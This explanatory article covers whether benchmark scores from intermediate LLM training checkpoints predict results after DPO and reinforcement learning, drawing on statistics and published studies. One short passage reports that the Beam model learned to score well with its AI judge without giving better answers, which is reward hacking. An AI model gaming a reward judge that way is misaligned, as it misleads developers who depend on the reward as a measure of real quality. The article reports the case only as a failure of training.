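# Predicting a language model's final capability and risks from benchmark scores taken partway through training

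## What are the training stages, and what can a score taken between them be asked to predict?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train it in stages, each with its own data and objective, and the public gets the version from the last stage. At any point during training, developers can save a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. This copy, called a checkpoint, is a working model that they can train further or test on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers.

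An intermediate score is a benchmark result from before a later training stage. The final score is the result on the same benchmark after that stage, and the gain is the final score minus the intermediate score. Developers and safety evaluators would like to forecast from intermediate scores because later stages take time and money, and because a finished model may have dangerous abilities that its checkpoints lacked. How accurately they can forecast depends a good deal on what they want to predict.

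### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

Pretraining is the first stage and uses by far the most data. The model processes a very large and varied body of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The error at each position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token, and the pretraining loss is the average of these errors. A probability of one in four gives an error of 1.39, and a probability of nine in ten gives 0.11, so a lower loss means better predictions.

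Mid-training generally keeps the next-token objective but changes the training text. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists mathematics, coding, reasoning and the handling of long documents among the abilities that mid-training targets. According to *OctoThinker* (2025), the term reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically with less data than pretraining and more than post-training. Mid-training data often includes text written as instructions and answers, so a "base model", the usual name for a model before post-training, may already have had plenty of practice at the format of the test.

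Everything after that is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate good responses to example prompts, still by predicting tokens. Preference training uses judgements about which of two responses is better. One method fits a separate reward model to these judgements, then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model against it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and directly raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones.

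Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program instead of judgement to decide whether the model's answer to a problem, usually in mathematics or code, is right. *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented post-training pipeline, rewards only answers that pass this check. A common algorithm for this stage, GRPO, samples a group of answers to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every answer in the group is wrong, none scores above the average, so the model learns nothing from that prompt.

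Some open models, including Olmo 3, go through the whole sequence in order, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents that model's training stage by stage. By 2026 the leading commercial models go through many rounds of post-training, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Their developers can therefore take intermediate scores at many more points, and more training follows each score.

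*Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) writes the goal of training as an equation in which the developer chooses the pretrained, mid-trained and post-trained models jointly to maximise the task score after the last stage. The equation does not require the best available score after pretraining or mid-training. Picking the top-scoring model at every stage is a shortcut that works only to the extent that intermediate scores predict final ones.

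### Pass@1 and pass@k

Most scores in this field are accuracies. A language model samples its answers at random, so its accuracy depends on how many attempts it is allowed at each problem. Pass@1 is the share of problems the model gets right in one attempt, and pass@k is the share it gets right in at least one of k attempts.

A model can solve many more problems when it gets many tries at each one than when it gets a single try. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested OpenAI's Codex model on 164 programming problems, running each program it wrote against unit tests. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred, where a problem counted as solved if at least one sample passed. On three of the problems, for example, a single sample had a probability of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 of passing. The chance of at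 least one success in k independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance of success on a single try. Ten tries therefore give nearly 100%, 84% and 5% on these problems, and a hundred tries give 39% on the hardest.

Pass@k can also distinguish between models with the same pass@1. Suppose one model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while another has a 50% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but with five attempts per problem, the first model still scores 50% while the second scores 97%. The second model has better coverage because it gives some probability to good answers on every problem.

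In practice nobody knows p. An evaluator draws n answers to a problem, counts the c correct ones, and might be tempted to put c/n into the formula above. Chen and colleagues showed that this gives a biased result, and they used another estimator:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and the evaluator averages the result over all problems. Suppose a model answers a problem ten times and is right twice. For k = 5, there are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to pick five of the ten answers, and C(8, 5) = 56 of them contain only wrong answers. The estimate is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. Using c/n = 0.2 as the success rate would give 1 − 0.8^5, or about 0.67.

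The estimator is unbiased because any five of the ten answers are five independent draws from the model, as *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) explains. Each subset therefore gives a fair test of "at least one right in five", and the formula averages that test over every subset. The same paper proves that no unbiased estimator exists when n is smaller than k, so ten answers cannot give an unbiased pass@100. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) warns against using the formula with n as the number of test cases run on one program, because those are not independent attempts at the problem. The result also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the answers are. For one mid-sized model, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

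### Three things to predict

Take five invented checkpoints, all of which go through the same later training stage.

| Checkpoint | Intermediate score | Final score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| B | 45 | 62 | 17 |
| C | 50 | 64 | 14 |
| D | 55 | 66 | 11 |
| E | 60 | 68 | 8 |

Whether the intermediate score predicts the result of training depends on which result is meant. In this table, every final score equals 44 plus 0.4 times the intermediate score, so the two have a correlation of +1 and the ranking is the same before and after training. Every gain equals 44 minus 0.6 times the intermediate score, so gains have a correlation of −1 with the intermediate score. A researcher could truthfully report from this table either that strong checkpoints end up strongest or that they benefit least from training.

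If the final column instead showed all five checkpoints within a few tenths of a point of 64, in no particular order, the intermediate score would be useless for ranking them by final score. But anyone could forecast the final score (about 64) and the gain (about 64 minus the intermediate score) almost perfectly.

The negative correlation with gain deserves suspicion whenever it turns up, since it can arise from arithmetic alone. The intermediate score is part of the gain, with a minus sign. Medical statisticians have studied this for decades, because clinical trials also compare patients before and after. Clifton and Clifton (2019), in *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score*, give the general formula. In the terms used here, with r for the correlation between intermediate and final scores, it reads:

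correlation with gain = (r × SD of final scores − SD of intermediate scores) / SD of gains

SD is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Since r cannot exceed 1, the result is positive only if the final scores are more spread out than the intermediate ones. Training that brings the checkpoints' scores closer together, as in the table, makes it negative. In *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, a paper on recovery from stroke, Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues (2022) point out that even two unrelated sets of scores with equal spread give −0.71, but they do not conclude that such correlations are worthless. If the spread has really shrunk, the analyst has to find out why. For language models, possible causes include weak checkpoints having more left to learn and strong ones already scoring near the benchmark's maximum.

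Chance makes the pattern stronger. Suppose checkpoint C scores 48 instead of 50 by chance. Its final score is still 64, so its gain appears to be 16 rather than 14. Chance has lowered the intermediate score and raised the apparent gain by the same two points, an effect called regression to the mean.

The right target depends on who will use the prediction. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) describes companies where one team does the supervised fine-tuning and another the reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning team produces many checkpoints, but the reinforcement learning team can train only a few of them (a single run took up to five days in the paper's experiments), so both teams need the ranking. A manager deciding whether the reinforcement learning stage is worth paying for needs the gain. People who judge risk before a model is finished need the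 final level of a dangerous ability, and the order of the candidates hardly matters to them. Underestimating that level is the more harmful mistake, so they keep a safety margin between the measured score and the danger threshold.

### Measuring how good a forecast is

Studies in this literature mostly use two statistics. One is Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces the scores with their ranks and correlates the ranks. It runs from −1 for a reversed order to +1 for an identical one. With no ties it equals 1 − 6S / (m(m² − 1)), where m is the number of checkpoints and S is the sum of the squared differences in rank. If the five checkpoints keep their order except that D and E trade places, S is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Despite this high correlation, the team that trained only the top scorer picked the wrong checkpoint.

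R-squared measures how closely forecasts match the final scores themselves. The analyst fits a rule, usually a straight line, to some checkpoints whose final scores are known, then uses it to forecast the final scores of held-out checkpoints. R-squared is 1 minus the sum of squared forecast errors divided by the sum of squared distances of the true scores from their average. A value of 1 means perfect forecasts, and 0 means the forecasts are no better than guessing the average every time. Kang and colleagues fitted their line to a random half of their checkpoints, tested it on the other half, and repeated the split 100 times. Holding checkpoints out matters because a line can fit a few points closely and still forecast others poorly.

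R-squared and Spearman correlation can give very different results for the same forecasts. If three held-out checkpoints finish at 62, 64 and 66, forecasts of 63, 64 and 65 give an R-squared of 0.75. Forecasts of 66, 68 and 70 put the checkpoints in perfect order, for a Spearman correlation of 1, but each is four points too high, so R-squared is −5. The second set would work well for a team choosing a checkpoint, but a team that needed to know the final scores would do better with a forecast of 64, the mean, for all three.

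When the intermediate score is known, forecasting the final score is the same task as forecasting the gain if errors are measured in points, since a forecast that misses the final score by two points also misses the gain by two. The R-squared can still differ, because the gains and the final scores have different spreads. Goldsmith and colleagues prefer to compare models of recovery by their typical error on held-out patients, and doing the same here would avoid some confusion.

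### Noise and narrow fields

All of this assumes exact scores, but real scores come from a limited number of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool, which gives an accuracy p on n questions a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). With 500 questions and an accuracy of 60%, the standard error is 2.2 points, so the 95% interval extends more than four points either way. Neighbouring checkpoints in the table finish two points apart, so a single run of a test this size could easily put them in the wrong order.

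The two-point figure overstates the problem when all checkpoints answer the same questions, because the luck in which questions were chosen is then common to all their scores. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this "data noise" from "prediction noise", the variation in a model's answers to one fixed question. When he compared two training runs from the same checkpoint question by question, on the 500 software tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the data noise was only about a sixth of the prediction noise. Averaging reduces prediction noise, and averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference between the runs from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5. Asking each question several times also helps, but the benefit is limited. In Miller's worked case, where difficulty is spread evenly, four answers per question halve the variance of a single model's score,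 and no number of answers can remove more than two-thirds of it.

Any remaining noise pulls correlations towards zero. *Reliability and statistical power* restates the old formula that the observed correlation equals the true one times the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. *The reliability paradox* defines reliability as the share of the total variance that comes from real differences between individuals, which here are checkpoints. Suppose the table holds the true scores, and each measurement has an independent standard error of two points, or a variance of 4. The intermediate scores have a variance of 50, so their reliability is 50/54, or 0.93. The final scores have a variance of 8, so their reliability is 8/12, or 0.67. A perfect correlation between the true scores would then appear, on average, as a correlation of about 0.79.

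Now let the five candidates be closer together, with true intermediate scores of 48, 49, 50, 51 and 52, and let the same line govern what training does to them. The final scores run from 63.2 to 64.8. The reliabilities drop to 0.33 and 0.07, and the expected correlation drops to 0.16. Nothing about the training has changed, and the underlying relationship is still perfect. Cutting the standard error to half a point would bring the figure back to roughly 0.71. (With only five checkpoints, any one experiment could land far from these averages.)

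*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) found the same interplay between spread and noise in real benchmarks. It used models that an earlier project had trained on 25 different datasets, and measured how often the dataset that produced the better of two small models also produced the better of two large ones. Neither the spread of scores on a benchmark nor the noise in them predicted this well alone, but the ratio of spread to noise accounted for 63% of the variation between benchmarks. These predictions run from small models to large ones rather than from one training stage to the next, but small spread and high noise also make intermediate scores less predictive.

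The checkpoints that go on to reinforcement learning often have similar scores, because developers rarely do a large reinforcement learning run on a checkpoint that looks poor. Admissions officers have the same problem because they never see how rejected applicants would have done. Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017), in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, simulated 1,000 applicants whose entrance test scores correlated 0.57 with later success. Among the 20% with the best combined test scores and school grades, the correlation was 0.37. Part of the drop came from the narrower range of scores, and part from the selection rule, which let good grades make up for a weak test.

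A low correlation among a developer's last few candidates is therefore good evidence that intermediate scores will not help much in choosing among them, but poor evidence that the scores are useless for sorting the whole field.

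## Does the score after supervised fine-tuning predict what preference training will add?

On the evidence so far, the score after supervised fine-tuning only loosely predicts what preference training will add. When researchers run the same preference training on checkpoints with different amounts of supervised fine-tuning, the checkpoint that starts with the higher score usually finishes higher too. But weaker checkpoints have sometimes finished ahead of stronger ones, and among checkpoints with equal scores, some have improved while others got worse. The evidence is also thin, because the preference-training experiments that follow each compare only a handful of checkpoints, and none reports a correlation between scores before and after training. Kang and colleagues did report one over many checkpoints, but for reinforcement learning, and they did not test DPO.

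The mathematics of preference training gives some idea of what to expect, because the supervised model enters it in more than one place.

### The DPO loss

DPO learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. Write x for the prompt, y_w for the chosen response, y_l for the rejected one, and π(y|x) for the probability that a model gives to a response y. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, write the loss on a pair as:

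loss = −log σ( β log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

Here π is the model in training, and π_ref, the reference model, is a frozen copy of the supervised model. Each logarithm measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of a response since the supervised stage. The coefficient β scales both logarithms, and the difference between them is the margin in favour of the chosen response. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns this margin into an estimated probability that the chosen response is the better one. The loss is small when that estimate is close to 1.

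At the first step the model and its reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69 on every pair. This is true however good the supervised model is, so the initial loss doesn't help with forecasting. Suppose training then makes the chosen response 7.4 times as likely as before (a logarithm of 2) and the rejected one one-twentieth as likely (a logarithm of −3). With β at 0.1, the margin is 0.5, σ is 0.62 and the loss is 0.47. Each training step pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down in proportion to σ(−margin). That factor has now fallen from 0.5 to 0.38, so a pair has less influence on training once the model separates it well.

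The supervised model also determines where training is heading. Assume that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards. The policy that minimises the loss is then:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

Here r is the true reward. Ideal preference training reweights the supervised model's probabilities, so a response with probability zero stays at zero however good it is. A larger β keeps the result closer to the supervised model.

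If every good answer has a reward 0.4 higher than every bad one and β is 0.1, reweighting multiplies the odds of a good answer by e^4, or about 55.

| Chance of a good answer before | Chance after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.5 |
| 1% | 36% | 35 |
| 10% | 86% | 76 |
| 90% | 99.8% | 10 |

In the table, checkpoints with higher intermediate scores also have higher final scores, so their ranking stays the same. The gain rises and then falls as the intermediate score increases. Two checkpoints that start about one point apart, at 0.01% and 1%, finish 35 points apart. When good answers are rare, a small difference in accuracy can mean a hundredfold difference in the probability of producing a good answer that training can reinforce.

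Real training falls short of this ideal, since data and training time are limited and the preferences may reward something other than what the benchmark measures. Pan and colleagues also derive a result that drops the Bradley–Terry assumption. If chosen and rejected responses come independently from two distributions, π_w and π_l, the minimiser is:

π_DPO(y|x) ∝ [π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x)]^(1/β) × π_ref(y|x)

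When β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the supervised model itself, π_l and π_ref cancel, leaving only the distribution of the chosen responses. The supervised model's score would then have no bearing on the final score. So in theory, β and the source of the pairs determine how strongly the result depends on the supervised model.

### Reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback fits its reward model to the same kind of pairs. Under Bradley–Terry, the loss for this step is −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), which has the same form as the DPO loss with explicit rewards in place of the scaled logarithms. An algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) then trains the language model on the reward model's scores for its responses. The quantity it maximises is:

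average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over the model's own responses. It starts at zero and grows as the model moves away from the supervised version, so it penalizes drift. If the Bradley–Terry assumption holds, this objective and the DPO loss have the same ideal solution, so the table above applies to both. In practice, they use responses from different sources. DPO can raise the probability of a response the model did not generate, whereas the reward model scores only the language model's own responses, which at first come from the supervised version.

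With AI feedback, a language model judges the answers. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one such system. For each prompt, Reflection stored a fixed "anchor" answer from another model. A judge model compared each of Beam's final answers with the anchor on nine attributes, such as correctness, clarity and tone, and gave a verdict on a five-level scale from strongly disfavoured to strongly favoured. Reflection converted the verdicts into rewards between 0 and 1, subtracted a penalty for long answers, and trained Beam on the results with GRPO. Every two weeks it also collected new human ratings on 200 to 300 prompts, with five annotators for each pair of answers, to keep the automatic judges in line with human opinion.

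In those ratings, coverage (whether an answer dealt with every part of the request) had the most influence on people's overall preferences while the checkpoints were weak. As the checkpoints improved, coverage mattered less and focus mattered more. Preference ratings from before and after training therefore measure somewhat different things, which makes preference scores harder to forecast.

The reward can also fail. Under Reflection's first recipe, Beam's rating on held-out prompts peaked early and then collapsed, because the model had learned to score well with the judge without giving better answers. Under a second recipe the rating levelled off early, and only the final recipe raised it steadily. Nobody could have predicted the collapse from a supervised checkpoint's score, because the fault was in the reward.

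### How much supervised fine-tuning should come first?

Two recent experiments seem to support opposite advice. In *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that making smaller updates during supervised fine-tuning led to better results after preference training. They argue that ordinary supervised fine-tuning is a special case of learning a reward, in which the term that should hold the model near its pretrained version drops out of the gradient. As a crude substitute for that term, they cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ for Llama-3-8B and 1 × 10⁻⁶ for Mistral-7B. They fine-tuned both models on the chat dataset UltraChat-200K, then trained them with DPO on a fixed set of preference pairs, UltraFeedback.

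The main test was AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares the tested model's answers to 805 questions with those of a strong baseline model. The score is the percentage of wins, corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers. The table also includes two other supervised losses that Wang and colleagues tried, both of which keep the missing term.

| Supervised stage | Llama, before DPO | Llama, after DPO | Mistral, before DPO | Mistral, after DPO |
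|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual learning rate | 5.8 | 17.3 | 5.7 | 15.6 |
| Lower learning rate | 6.3 | 19.4 | 6.7 | 21.5 |
| Pearson loss | 5.1 | 20.1 | 6.2 | 23.1 |
| Squared Hellinger loss | 4.8 | 19.6 | 6.5 | 23.6 |

Lowering the learning rate raised the score after supervised fine-tuning by 0.5 points on Llama and 1.0 on Mistral. It raised the score after DPO by 2.1 points on Llama and 5.9 on Mistral. With SimPO, a related method that uses no reference model, the difference on Llama was 5 points (23.5 against 28.5). So the supervised stage still matters when preference training follows it.

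With 805 questions, a score of 6% has a standard error of up to 0.8 points, so the supervised scores were too imprecise to distinguish the two learning rates reliably. The 5.9-point difference on Mistral after DPO is about three standard errors and probably real, but the 2.1-point difference on Llama could be noise. The checkpoints with the usual learning rate came from an earlier project's public release, so differences in training software may have contributed to the score differences.

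The last two rows are the clearest exception to the rule that higher scores stay higher. On both base models, the alternative losses scored lower than the low learning rate after supervised fine-tuning but higher after DPO. Wang and colleagues conclude that a better supervised checkpoint does not necessarily lead to a better DPO result, though the margins on Llama are under a point. Across all four rows, the rank correlation between the scores before and after DPO is −0.6 for Llama and +0.4 for Mistral. Neither figure means much, because shuffling four checkpoints at random gives a correlation of 0.8 or more one time in six, and these four started within 1.5 points of each other.

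Li, Yu and Wang (2026), in *From SFT to RL*, give the opposite advice for a different problem, finding security vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on a larger model's worked reasoning for up to five epochs (passes through the data). Each test item pairs a vulnerable piece of code with its patched version. The model gets credit only if it identifies the root cause in the vulnerable code and recognises that the patched code does not have the flaw. The score is the average over eight attempts.

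Qwen3-4B scored 7.45% before any of this training, 14.95% after supervised fine-tuning and 16.94% after DPO. Longer supervised fine-tuning improved the supervised score and the DPO score together. DPO from the five-epoch checkpoint did 34.9% better, in relative terms, than DPO from the one-epoch checkpoint, which puts the latter at about 12.6%. That is lower than the 14.95% that supervised fine-tuning reached by itself, so DPO did not make up for the missing epochs. (GRPO behaved differently in the same study and did worse from the five-epoch checkpoint than from the three-epoch one.)

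In both main results, the checkpoint with the higher score after supervised fine-tuning also scored higher after DPO. The results conflict only on a separate question, whether more supervised fine-tuning is good for the model.

The amount of training alone does not explain the disagreement. Wang and colleagues also ran DPO from checkpoints saved early in the supervised stage, and the results rose quickly and had largely settled by step 150, which at 128 examples per step is about a tenth of one pass through UltraChat. Li and colleagues were still seeing improvement after five passes. A base model needs little training to produce chat answers in the right form, but the vulnerability task is hard for a 4-billion-parameter model, and supervised fine-tuning doubled the model's score on it.

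The choice of metric explains more. All of Wang's supervised checkpoints lost at least 93% of their comparisons with a much stronger rival, so their scores could differ only slightly. DPO raised those scores and widened the differences between them. The vulnerability score left more room for differences, and it measured exactly the skill that both training stages taught.

The source of the preference pairs is another likely factor. Wang's checkpoints all trained on the same pairs. Li and colleagues sampled eight responses per problem from the supervised model and paired correct responses with incorrect ones, so a problem yielded a pair only if the eight included at least one of each. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 34% chance of meeting that condition, and one that solves it 15% of the time has a 73% chance. A better supervised model thus produces more preference data.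 ORPO, a method that combines imitation and preference learning and typically takes its pairs from a stronger teacher model, gained only 14.5% from the extra epochs. That fits the explanation, although ORPO also differs from DPO in having no reference model.

The supervised score can matter little when both stages train the model on the same information, as a much smaller experiment shows. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Each preference pair consisted of the correct label and the incorrect one, so the pairs added no information to the supervised examples. DPO raised accuracy from 89.24% to 89.77% after three epochs of supervised fine-tuning, and from 89.87% to 90.05% after nine. DPO with no supervised fine-tuning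 reached 89.46%.

The stronger checkpoint stayed ahead, but the weaker one gained more, so the gap narrowed from 0.63 points to 0.28. These differences are only suggestive because each setting was run once. The result may also depend on the loss, which, as Feng and Yang print it, has no reference terms and so would not tie the model to its starting point.

If preference training adds little, there may be no gain to predict. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) had experts write training data based on Islamic ethical and legal traditions, then compared models in a blind test on 150 prompts. Assessors preferred the model trained on the supervised examples in 51.3% of judgements and the baseline in 14.4%. Adding preference pairs produced a split of 28.0% to 20.9%, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.166).

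### Checkpoints that look saturated

A checkpoint that further supervised fine-tuning no longer improves, or even makes worse, may not have reached its limit, and preference training may still improve it. Olmo 3 reports this result from a similar test on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model.

The supervised checkpoint averaged 70.3 over ten benchmarks. Fine-tuning it to imitate responses from Qwen3 32B, a much stronger model that averaged 83.2 on the same benchmarks, lowered its average to 64.5, with a drop on every benchmark. DPO with the same responses as the chosen side of each pair, and responses from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B (average 35.1) as the rejected side, raised the checkpoint's average from 70.3 to 72.9. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the checkpoint went from 58.8 to 52.8 with imitation and to 66.3 with DPO.

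The developers suspect that the Qwen responses were worse than the examples the checkpoint had already learned from, so imitating them made it worse. The formula from Pan and colleagues may explain why DPO could still use them. Imitation moves the model towards the chosen responses themselves, whereas DPO multiplies the supervised model's probabilities by the ratio of chosen to rejected probabilities. This favours whatever the strong model does more often than the weak one and leaves the rest of the supervised model's behaviour unchanged.

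Pan and colleagues found that DPO performance rose consistently when they improved the chosen responses, but changed little when they held those fixed and varied the quality of the rejected ones. The Olmo developers hold instead that the contrast between the two matters most. Their comparison of imitation with DPO does not settle the disagreement, because it used a single set of rejected responses. The result is also consistent with Pan and colleagues' view that DPO is unlikely to take a model far beyond the quality of its chosen responses, since the score after DPO, 72.9, is still well below 83.2.

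Either way, a plateau in supervised fine-tuning is evidence about more supervised fine-tuning on similar data, but little evidence about a method that uses the data differently. The supervised score also didn't show how much room for improvement was left, because the same score of 70.3 preceded both the fall and the rise.

The Olmo developers also tested whether the supervised model or the DPO model was the better starting point for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They ran 1,000 steps from each.

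| Training | Average of ten benchmarks | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
| SFT + DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| SFT + RLVR | 71.9 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| SFT + DPO + RLVR | 74.1 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

On the benchmark average, the model with the higher intermediate score also finished higher, but it gained slightly less (1.4 points against 1.8). Results on individual benchmarks were less consistent. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, the DPO model started two points behind and finished about level. On the programming test LiveCodeBench, its lead shrank during reinforcement learning, but it still finished ahead. Each figure comes from a single evaluation run, so a difference of about a point on one benchmark is weak evidence.

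Beyond making the model's usual answers more reliable, DPO also let it solve AIME problems that the supervised model rarely or never solved. The DPO model had a higher pass@k than the supervised model even with 32 attempts, although its answers were less varied.

The 32-billion-parameter Olmo models show that a model with a low score after supervised fine-tuning can still improve a lot. The supervised checkpoint of the Instruct model, which answers without long reasoning, scored 8.2 on AIME 2025. DPO raised this to 23.3 and reinforcement learning to 57.9. The reasoning model went from 66.2 to 70.7 and, after an extended reinforcement learning run, to 78.1. The two models had different training data, so the comparison is not controlled, but it would have been hard to predict from the 8.2 that the Instruct model would finish within 21 points of the reasoning model. Scores can also fall in later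 stages. The Instruct model's AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 42.2 to 69.7 with DPO, then dropped to 59.8 after reinforcement learning.

### Equal scores, different results

The most direct way to test whether a score is enough to predict the effect of further training is to give the same training to two checkpoints with the same score. *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (2024) came close to this by accident. It applied DPO to Mistral-7B and to its instruction-tuned version, updating only small added sets of weights. On a test of toxic text, where a higher score means less toxicity, the pretrained model scored 1.26 before DPO and the instruction-tuned one scored 1.27.

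DPO on pairs that favoured harmless responses raised the instruction-tuned model's score to 3.52 and lowered the pretrained model's to −3.70. With pairs that favoured helpful responses, the gap was wider, at 2.17 against −9.38. The problem did not show up on a general knowledge test, where neither model's accuracy changed by more than about half a percentage point. The study's explanation is that a model without instruction tuning cannot represent the reward well enough for DPO to work.

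This case shows that one benchmark score can fail to reflect the property that determines whether preference training helps or harms. A developer would know without a score which of these two models had been through supervised fine-tuning. The rule also does not hold everywhere, since Feng and Yang's GPT-2 did nearly as well with DPO alone.

The result from Beam is harder to dismiss, because both checkpoints had been through supervised fine-tuning. Reflection measured conversational quality with Elo ratings, where the difference between two models' ratings gives the expected win rate of one against the other. Successive rounds of supervised fine-tuning raised Beam's rating at the start of reinforcement learning by about 100 points, which corresponds to an increase from 24% to 37% in its win rate against GLM 5.2, which is rated 1,000.

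Reflection then rewrote the reasoning in its supervised examples for multi-turn chat to make it more concise and less formulaic. The new checkpoint started at the same rating as the old one, but its rating rose much faster under an identical reinforcement learning recipe. Reflection calls this surprising, but doesn't report how much faster the rating rose or whether the old checkpoint would have caught up with enough training. On a fixed budget, a faster rise from the same starting rating means a higher final score.

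Two explanations seem plausible, although Reflection tested neither. First, the judge that supplied the rewards compared final answers, so better reasoning could help preference training without raising the rating. Second, a less formulaic model probably gives more varied answers to the same prompt. Because GRPO compares answers within a group, this variety would speed up learning even if the average answer were no better. Reflection did have some success forecasting particular behaviours from the supervised checkpoint, using equations that combine how common a behaviour is with how strongly the reward favours it.

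## Does a higher score before reinforcement learning lead to a higher score after it?

A higher score before reinforcement learning usually leads to a higher score after it, but there are enough exceptions that the highest-scoring checkpoint is often not the best one to train further. In the largest study of the question, accuracy after supervised fine-tuning had a rank correlation of 0.69 to 0.78 with accuracy after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and other measurements on the same checkpoints predicted that final accuracy better. Many of the exceptions come from supervised training that went on too long or used examples that were too easy.

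### The largest study

Kang and colleagues did this work at Meta, released it in October 2025 and published it at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, using more than a million GPU hours. For each model, they first trained it to imitate worked solutions to mathematics problems, then ran three passes of GRPO over a set of problems, sampling 16 answers per problem. The scores are averages over seven mathematics benchmarks, from grade-school problems to competition questions. Kang and colleagues averaged pass@1 over 64 attempts at each question and estimated pass@64 from 256 attempts, so the intermediate scores contain little prediction noise.

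The study has two experiments. In the first, all the supervised examples came from one dataset, and the checkpoints differed in the number of examples, the number of passes over them, and the learning rate. In the second, every checkpoint was trained for one pass, but on different data: the shortest solutions in a dataset, the longest, a random sample, or a mixture. The first experiment matches a team's decision about how to train on data it already has, and the second matches its decision about which data to use.

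The table gives the rank correlation between the forecast and the actual score after reinforcement learning, with the R-squared on held-out checkpoints in brackets.

| Measured after supervised fine-tuning | Amount of data, Llama | Amount of data, Mistral | Choice of data, Llama | Choice of data, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 0.75 (0.57) | 0.78 (0.29) | 0.69 (0.58) | 0.70 (0.73) |
| Pass@64 | 0.95 (0.87) | 0.92 (0.57) | 0.94 (0.92) | 0.98 (0.98) |
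| Loss on held-out examples | 0.94 (0.88) | 0.90 (0.79) | – | – |

Pass@1 ranked the checkpoints moderately well but was much worse at forecasting their final scores. One linear fit to the Llama checkpoints of the first experiment explained 43% of the variance in final scores. On Mistral, held-out forecasts from pass@1 were only a little better than always guessing the average.

Pass@64 did better than pass@1 in every column, which fits the fact that GRPO can reinforce a correct answer only if the model sometimes produces it. In the first experiment, pass@64 and held-out loss performed about equally well on Llama. On Mistral, pass@64 ranked the checkpoints about as well as held-out loss did (0.92 against 0.90) but forecast their scores less accurately (0.57 against 0.79). Ranking checkpoints by pass@64 requires no reinforcement learning, but forecasting their scores requires a few complete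 runs to fit the line. In the second experiment, three runs on Llama were enough to forecast the other 14 checkpoints with an R-squared of 0.89.

These correlations are imprecise because each is calculated from only 10 to 17 supervised checkpoints. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.75 from 16 checkpoints has a 95% interval of about 0.4 to 0.9, and one of 0.78 from ten checkpoints has an interval of about 0.3 to 0.95. In the second experiment, the rank correlations are also averages over three groups of checkpoints with similar training budgets. Mistral had 12 checkpoints, or four per group on average. In a group of four, swapping two adjacent ranks lowers a perfect correlation to 0.8. The advantage of pass@64 over pass@1 is still credible, since it appears on both models, in both experiments and on both statistics.

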